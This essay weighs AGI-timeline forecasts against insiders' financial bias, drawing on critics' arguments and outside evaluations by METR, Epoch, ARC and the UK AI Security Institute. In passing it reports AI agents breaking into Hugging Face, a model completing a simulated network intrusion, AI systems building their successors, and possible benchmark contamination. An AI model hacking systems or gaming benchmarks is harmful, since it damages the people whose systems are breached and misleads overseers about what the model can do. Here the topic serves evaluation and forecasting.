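A biased source can also be very informative when it says something unexpected, as when an AI company tells its investors not to expect AGI for thirty years. The partly biased source in the table says yes 90% of the time if AGI is coming and 60% of the time if it isn't, so it says no 10% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. If it says no, the reader should lower her probability that AGI is coming from 20% to about 6%, the same as she would after a "no" from the neutral expert.

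The number of people who hold a view also matters, provided that they think for themselves. If ten partly biased researchers reached their views independently, their ratios would multiply to about 58, and the reader should go from 20% to more than 90%. If all ten took their date from the same report, their views count as one, and she should be at about 27%. For someone weighing a survey of insiders, it may therefore matter more that they read the same forecasts and socialize with each other than that they own shares.

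### The same test for sceptics

People who say AGI is far away also have interests at stake, though generally smaller ones. Yann LeCun, for example, has a new company. Institutes that criticise AI attract like-minded people, just as AI companies do. If such ties make insiders' testimony worthless, the same is true of sceptics' testimony.

Suppose a sceptic is exactly as biased as the partly biased insider, but in the opposite direction. He says no in 90% of the futures in which AGI isn't coming and in 60% of those in which it is. If the reader hears only him, her estimate of the chance that AGI is coming falls from 20% to 14%. If she also hears the insider, and the two men formed their views independently, their opinions cancel out and her estimate stays at 20%. A sceptic who would say no whether or not AGI was coming doesn't change her estimate.

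LeCun had a low opinion of language models before he started his company, so that opinion can't have come from running it. The same defence applies to Shane Legg, who made his forecast for 2028 before the AI boom, and it would be unfair to accept it for only one of them.

A critic who says that nobody with an interest deserves belief goes too far. Very few people know a lot about AI and have no stake in it. Academics need grants, journalists need stories, and the critic has a position to defend. A rule that excludes all of them excludes the critic who proposed it, which is the self-defeat that Srinivasan warns about. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they weight testimony instead of excluding it. Testimony with a ratio of 1.5 is still weak evidence, and testimony against the source's own interest can be strong evidence.

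A reader can also check some things without taking anybody's word for them. She can try a model herself, or read Dung's argument and look for a bad premise. If she threw out everyone's testimony, she would still need a starting figure. The 20% in the example also has an origin, and most people who have a figure like that in mind got it from somebody else. Without testimony, she would have to base hers on what she could find out about the machines.

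## The critics' direct arguments about the technology

Emily Bender was making arguments about the technology before she became known for criticising the people who sell it. When OpenAI's best model was still GPT-2, Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), on natural language understanding. Its central argument, which doesn't depend on anybody's motives, is that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language means. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter and won a prize at a leading conference in the field.

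### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. *Meaning* is the link between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict text. They argue that such a model can't learn meaning because its training data contain the words but not what the writers were trying to communicate.

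They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer almost anything A says. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

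Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say on similar occasions. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks, and she begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't help. Bender and Koller say more listening wouldn't have prepared it, because people constantly have new things to say.

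They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, and one of its suggestions was to take a stick and "punch the bear". They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". None of its five answers was right, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. That prediction had failed before they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text but could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few worked examples.

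Bender and Koller could reply that GPT-3 got the sums right without understanding numbers, but that would turn their argument into an older one. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would. Searle concluded that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Because the man answers just as well without understanding, a lack of understanding in this sense is no reason to expect any AI ability to arrive late. Bender and Koller's original argument does bear on timing, because they went further than Searle and said that a machine without understanding would eventually fail at something and so reveal that it doesn't understand.

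The evidence from 2026 is mostly against the argument that AI systems need understanding to have dangerous abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, whether or not they understood what they were doing. Bender and Koller themselves allowed that accurate translation might not require understanding, and nobody has shown that hacking does.

They also made exceptions, which now cover most of the leading systems. They said a model might learn some meaning if its data linked words to something else, such as photographs, or if computer code came with tests showing what the code should do. Developers now train models on captioned images, and on programming tasks in which the model runs its code and learns from the result.

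In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had written an entire operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined the claim with three colleagues. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not checked whether its agents copied any of the simple operating systems that students often write and put online. The five still thought the experiment added to the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

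Current systems have something like the octopus's trouble with the catapult. In August 2026, the newsletter Turing Post described ASI-Bench, a benchmark of sixty research projects from eleven sciences, which models attempt with varying amounts of help. Their scores dropped steeply when they had to work without a written procedure. This is a good reason to doubt that today's models can do independent research, but a critic would still need an argument like Bender and Koller's to show that no language model ever will.

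In 2021 Bender and Timnit Gebru, with two colleagues, published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper over which Gebru lost her job at Google. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". People now use "stochastic parrots" as a verdict on what language models can do, but most of the paper is about the electricity the models use, the datasets too large for anyone to check, the prejudices that models pick up from those datasets, and the other research that people neglect. These are reasons to build smaller models, and they apply however soon AGI might arrive.

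In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their 2025 book, Bender and Hanna still object to "false equivalences" between brains and computers. They accept that some narrow, well-tested tools are useful, such as spell-checkers and software that tells radiologists which part of a scan to look at. Most of their examples are products that people trusted too much. In 2017, for instance, Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". That error is weak evidence about what AI systems will be like in 2030.

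In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but granted that existing models "arguably" have a form of intelligence and understanding.

### Can a date for AGI be true or false?

According to Bender and Hanna, the term "artificial intelligence" wasn't very coherent even when it was new. John McCarthy chose it for a summer workshop in 1956, partly to keep out Norbert Wiener, whose field of cybernetics covered similar ground. Critics say "artificial general intelligence" is no better. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a 2025 guide to their views, in AI as Normal Technology, that we may not know whether somebody has built AGI even after it happens. If so, "AGI by 2030" may be neither true nor false, because nobody has settled what would make it true.

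A sentence with a vague word in it can still be true or false. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet "he will be bald by fifty" is false if he turns fifty with a full head of hair. "AGI by 2020" was false on every definition in serious use. Critics who cite the field's failed predictions, such as Herbert Simon's, are treating them as false, so they can't consistently say that such predictions are neither true nor false.

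Vague definitions of AGI cause more trouble as systems approach the threshold. In 2030 one company may announce AGI while its rivals deny it, and each may be right by its own definition. If survey respondents mean different things by AGI, the average of their dates doesn't predict when any particular definition will be met. Narayanan and Kapoor point out another problem with defining AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move on to other work, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. A forecaster can avoid this by using a fixed list, such as everything people were paid to do at a computer in 2025.

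She can also name a task instead of using the word, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe a problem with this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). The forecasting site Metaculus had defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in maths, physics and computer science, and its users gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor called the definition so "watered down" that it meant little for AI's effects on the world. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers spend little of their time answering exam questions.

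Forecasts should specify what people are worried about. For example, "By the end of 2028, an AI system will choose a research question, run the experiments and write a paper that a leading conference accepts, without human help" is long-winded, but it has a date and can be tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made two predictions of this kind, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks and that people are already near the limit. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that both predictions are failing. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional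 canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's position, though it doesn't quite refute it. They had objected to an earlier test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. Refuting their position would take a study in which people did something clearly bad for themselves, which an ethics committee is unlikely to approve.

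They also count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. So when they call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, they are comparing AI with people who have AI to help them. If people with AI always matched AI alone, that would be reassuring only as long as the AI helping them did what they wanted. They admit that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves.

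### AI as normal technology

By "normal" in their title, Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that it will change the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They still think AI is important, and compare it to electricity. They describe four stages, each of which takes time: the invention of a method, such as the large language model; the products that companies make with it; the decisions of individuals and firms to use those products; and the wider changes in work and law that follow.

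The critics' main example is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines. Generative AI seems to have spread faster, since 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024. But most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

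Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

Radiology shows that AI's ability to do a task doesn't by itself determine how many people are employed to do it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. The hiring shows that he was wrong about jobs, but it isn't enough to establish how well the models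 read scans.

These arguments make a strong case against sudden mass unemployment, but they are hardly arguments about when a capability will exist, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't present them that way. They wrote in their guide that they expect slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because the effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, many readers took a new interest in the essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might have misunderstood it. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship they like, predicted that the title would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

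Slow adoption can delay a capability when a machine has to learn it from use. Ajeya Cotra raised this point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan. Developers have to run a self-driving car in real traffic to find its mistakes, and few people want to be in the car while it learns. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while developing self-driving cars has taken more than two decades. Slow adoption also reduces revenue, which leaves companies less to spend on training.

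The delay is shortest for work that a machine can practise and check on a computer, such as programming, mathematics and much hacking. The forecasts for 2030 rely heavily on these abilities because the forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

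In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, argues that no intelligence explosion is happening. I. J. Good described such an explosion in 1965, and sixty years later nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by a machine. But Good's explosion starts only when a machine is better than people at designing machines. No such machine existed in those sixty years, so both believers and sceptics would expect no explosion in that time. El Louadi also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose about fivefold. But the best models were scoring around 90% by 2024, so another gain of 16 points was impossible.

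In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude leads about a quarter of the work of building its next models (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate, and humans supervised the work. El Louadi's statement that no AI improves itself autonomously may therefore still be correct, but it is a weaker reason for confidence about 2030 than when he made it.

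Slow adoption offers even less protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. A criminal can use a new AI system against a hospital on the day it is released, even if the hospital takes ten years to approve it. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of jobs but not of safety, and whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had asked whether AI is normal at all. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on better defences, such as finding software flaws before attackers do and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

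Richards and colleagues offer a physical reason to expect extinction later than superintelligence. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive until machines could do all of that work, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software. This is a sensible argument about the timing of extinction, but it is less reassuring about the loss of control that Dung describes, because an AI in control could keep people doing that work.

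### Bulverism

In a 1940s essay, C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again. He can assume that his opponent's claim is wrong and explain what made him believe it. Lewis called this *Bulverism* and thought it had taken over the arguments of his time.

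Lewis thought we should explain why someone made a mistake only after showing that they made one. Suppose he calculates that he has a large balance at the bank, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend has to check the sums. Lewis's wishes don't matter if the sums are right, but they may well explain the error if the sums are wrong.

Bender and Hanna say that machines are not like brains, and then that claiming otherwise brings in "boatloads of money". El Louadi argues that evidence for an intelligence explosion is missing, then calls the fear of one an ideological distraction. Neither argument is Bulverism, because each offers a direct objection as well as a motive. But the explanation by motive depends on the objection being right. Money can help to explain why so many people mistakenly believe that large language models can become much more capable, but only if that belief is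 in fact a mistake.

Pointing to a motive can still support a direct objection that is good but not conclusive, because the motive may explain why thousands of well-informed engineers disagree with it. Giving a company's word less weight because it has something to sell isn't Bulverism, since doing so doesn't assume the company is wrong.

Some forecasts have already proved wrong, including Hinton's about radiologists, and it is reasonable to ask why so many people believed it. Narayanan and Kapoor's history of electricity is good evidence against predictions that AI will transform the whole economy within a year or two, and companies that sell AI to employers have an obvious reason to make such predictions. The objections to early dates for dangerous capabilities are weaker. The octopus argument is much less persuasive than it was in 2020, forecasters can answer the complaint about vague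 terms by defining them, and slow adoption delays only some abilities.

Defenders of the industry can also be Bulverists, who explain why an opponent holds a view instead of showing that it is wrong. A defender might say that a linguist dismisses language models only because they succeeded without much help from linguistics. That might be true of some linguists, but the defender would still have to show that the octopus argument fails.

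A forecast of AGI is harder to check than the claim in Lewis's example, which his friend could settle in ten minutes with the bank statement. Anyone checking the forecast first has to find figures that the companies didn't produce.

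## How much of the timing evidence comes from the industry

In the June 2026 blog post where it suggested slowing AI development, Anthropic also described how far Claude had taken over the work of building the next Claude. It reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software in May. Anthropic, which sells Claude and employs the engineers who use it, calculated this figure itself. Forecasters who give early dates for AGI rely heavily on figures like this.

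### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's post *When AI builds itself* gives several measures of how much Claude helps, and they differ widely. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March the company polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August it said that its AI research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to a summary of its Risk Report in the news feed of Webull, a share-trading app.

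Anthropic's own estimate for research is less than a quarter of its figure for code. Anyone who read "eight times as much code" as "eight times as fast towards AGI" was badly wrong, though Anthropic itself supplied the correction.

Polls of staff are a poor guide in any case. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without. METR's *Why donate?* says the trial found that such developers "systematically overestimate" how much the tools help. The tools have improved since, but programmers may be no better at judging their effect.

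Anthropic uses Claude to judge some of its measurements of Claude. In one test, the company picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad choice, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results, but the sessions are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

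Anthropic's September claim that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research comes from the company's R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research non-profit, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached level 4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area.

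A scale with steps can exaggerate a change. If Claude did 75% of the work on a task in February and 85% in August, and "leading" began at 80%, the task would count for nothing in February and in full in August, although Claude was doing only slightly more of it. The ratings also came from Anthropic's own models. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its employees have. If it does, they could check the index.

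OpenAI's claim to have built an automated "research intern" also rests on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every working day of its human researchers. This figure measures effort, so it includes time agents spent working without making progress. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents succeeded, and excluded cases with unclear outcomes. It also said that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as these figures suggest.

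Companies don't always gain by making their models look capable. In February Anthropic had to assess the risk that its models would automate research, and it argued that this was very unlikely to lead to catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but on other grounds, including its own tests. Evidence that Claude can do most of the work of building its successors may appeal to investors but worry regulators, so a reader can't assume that every company figure errs in the same direction.

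### Tests that need the companies' help

METR also produces the best-known outside evidence about timing. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic's post gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few tasks longer than that.

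The horizon used to double about every seven months, and Anthropic says it now doubles about every four. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it reaches a working month by about May 2027 and a working year by the summer of 2028. At the older rate, those dates become March 2028 and spring 2030.

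This calculation doesn't rely on any company's opinion, and it is the best support for the early dates. But it assumes that the trend continues, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It also concerns tidy tasks that someone has specified in advance and can score, so a model that succeeds half the time at year-long tasks of this kind might still be a poor manager.

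METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models, and it needs their permission to test a model before release, though anyone with enough money can test a model once it is on sale.

Epoch AI has closer financial ties to the industry. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know that OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to mention the company's involvement, and got it only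 shortly before OpenAI announced a high score for its model o3. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had managed less than 2%. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI may have used more computing power, and both the model and the set of problems had changed in the meantime. But it does show why it was worth waiting for Epoch's figure.

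The FrontierMath problems that OpenAI can't see provide a test for cheating, because a model trained on the answers should do much better on the problems OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. In the hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 OpenAI didn't have. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Ordinary mistakes turned out to be a bigger problem. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

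The outside testers are closely connected through funders and staff. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nearly $48 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), about 96% of the donations with a stated amount. Epoch also does work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and owns shares in AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both Epoch and METR. Ajeya Cotra, who made her forecasts at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR. Many of these people expected AGI before they had measured anything. That expectation probably affects what they choose to measure more than it affects the scores, since a model either solves a problem or doesn't.

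### Claude Mythos Preview and the British test

When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics called it marketing. At first, nearly all the evidence about the model came from Anthropic. The company reported that the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World, but outsiders couldn't buy the model to check.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview that month. British taxpayers fund the institute, and it writes its own tests, though Anthropic had to grant access to the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first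 model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. Still, the charge of "marketing" was wrong if it meant that Anthropic had made up the model's abilities. The announcement may also have been good publicity, but a hacking test can't settle that.

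The results provide little evidence about AGI, since the institute tested hacking and not, for example, whether the model could run a business or plan a research programme. They are more relevant to Leonard Dung's timing premise, since hacking is one of the abilities it concerns, but disempowering humanity would require far more than completing an undefended exercise three times in ten.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

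ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test. The foundation's creators, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also have a company that is looking for a different route to AGI, so they have no obvious reason to overstate OpenAI's progress.

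On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. It tested the same model with two different *harnesses*, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play to keep in view. The foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. It got 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the test "with a 99.9% score".

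Either score is defensible, depending on the purpose. The 99.9% score is the right one for a buyer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's software, and it seems fair to let a model keep notes, since people remember earlier levels without help. For comparisons with other companies' models, 62.7% is the better figure. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* concludes that neither the ARC score nor Astra's other records settle whether the model is AGI.

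ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score reflects how many actions a player needs as well as how many games it wins, and that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. This makes the result harder to dismiss as patient trial and error. But the games are small and a good move is always available, which isn't true of most jobs. For timelines, the rise from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in under six months matters more than the gap between the two scores, and ARC Prize measured that rise itself.

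### How much money distorts results elsewhere

Nobody seems to have measured how far financial interests distort AI timelines, but researchers have measured their effect in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pools research comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies had favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often.

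An effect of that size weakens evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials give a favourable result for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent result is then four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. If sponsored trials give 27% more favourable results and, in the worst case, all the extra ones are for drugs that don't work, a favourable sponsored result is still 1.7 times as likely if the drug works.

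The effect can be far larger. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. A drug trial has a control group and usually a plan written in advance, whereas someone writing a review can choose which studies to stress. Anthropic's post about its own productivity is more like the tobacco reviews in this respect, because the company chose which measures to publish. A FrontierMath score on problems that OpenAI has never seen is more like a trial.

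### Insiders' dates and outsiders' dates

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 people would probably be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so. Outsiders often give later dates, but usually for a different development. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, surveyed a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. FRI and Metaculus, a site where anyone can register a prediction, have both received grants from Open Philanthropy. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

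| Forecaster | Event | Date | Chance or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | A target |
| Jack Clark | AI trains its successor with no human help | End of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Their central estimate |
| Metaculus users | The first general AI system | October 2032 | Their central estimate |
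| FRI's superforecasters | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI's experts | The same | 2050 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace's researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | 50%, if science continues without major disruption |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because the questions differ. The "weakly general" system has to pass exams and finish an old video game, among other things, while the system in the question with the later date also has to assemble a model car. FRI's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which its experts gave an 80% chance. An expert who gave 80% and a median of 2050 would therefore be putting the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%.

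An AI that can build its successor might still be a worse lawyer than a good human one, so Clark and FRI's experts could both be right. But if automated AI research would quickly produce all other capabilities, as many insiders expect, then the two forecasts conflict, and a gap of more than twenty years is hard to explain by differences in definition.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than the forecaster's job does. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every *task*, although occupations are made up of tasks. By contrast, FRI found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists in the panel's early results, which it reported in November 2025.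 This counts against the idea that people in the industry have much shorter timelines than everyone else. It doesn't rule out a large bias among the few who own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, since "industry" covers many other companies.

### Who has been wrong

Insiders have often predicted advances too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably interpreted this as a forecast about Anthropic alone and judged that it probably hadn't come true. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code on the company's cautious measure, and 90% or more according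 to the company's leaders if scripts and experimental code count. Amodei's date was therefore wrong by most of a year for Anthropic, and by more for code in general, but he was right that a steep rise was coming.

Outsiders have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In 2022 FRI asked how likely it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and experts in the field said 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The mathematician Terence Tao saw some of the hardest FrontierMath problems in 2024 and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Less than two years later, OpenAI reported that Astra had solved 98% of an even harder set. In 2026 FRI wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that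 recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These missed forecasts were about tests, and a machine that wins a mathematics medal may still be unable to run a mathematics department. But they do show that forecasts from people with nothing to sell are not a safe standard for judging the industry's optimism. Armstrong and Sotala, who studied old AI predictions, also found that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' and like predictions that had already failed.

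### Which dates depend on the companies

When an executive says that AGI is two years away and offers no data, readers have only his word for it. He has a financial interest in the claim, and other executives have made it before and been wrong. The critique is strongest against predictions like this, and readers lose very little by ignoring them.

Dates around 2028 or 2030 have more support. Without the companies' reports about themselves, a forecaster would lose the 80%, the 26% and the research intern, but she would still have METR's trend, the British hacking tests and the ARC scores, all of which outsiders measured. Those make it plausible that AI will do very long software tasks by then. To forecast AGI by the same dates, she also has to assume that the trend continues and that skill at software leads to skill at nearly everything else. The companies' private data would be most useful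 on that point, which is also the one outsiders are least able to check.

The evidence for "by 2100" depends very little on trusting a company. Even Dung's evidence began in the industry, since OpenAI published the 2020 paper that made the scaling of language models famous. But DeepMind, a rival, revised the formula in 2022 using its own models, and Epoch's researchers later found errors in part of DeepMind's analysis. Their corrected figures still showed models improving smoothly with scale. The 80% chance of AGI this century comes from FRI's panel, many of whose members have no AI product to sell. Even after excluding every AI company employee from the panel, a critic would still have to explain why the other members think AGI is so likely.
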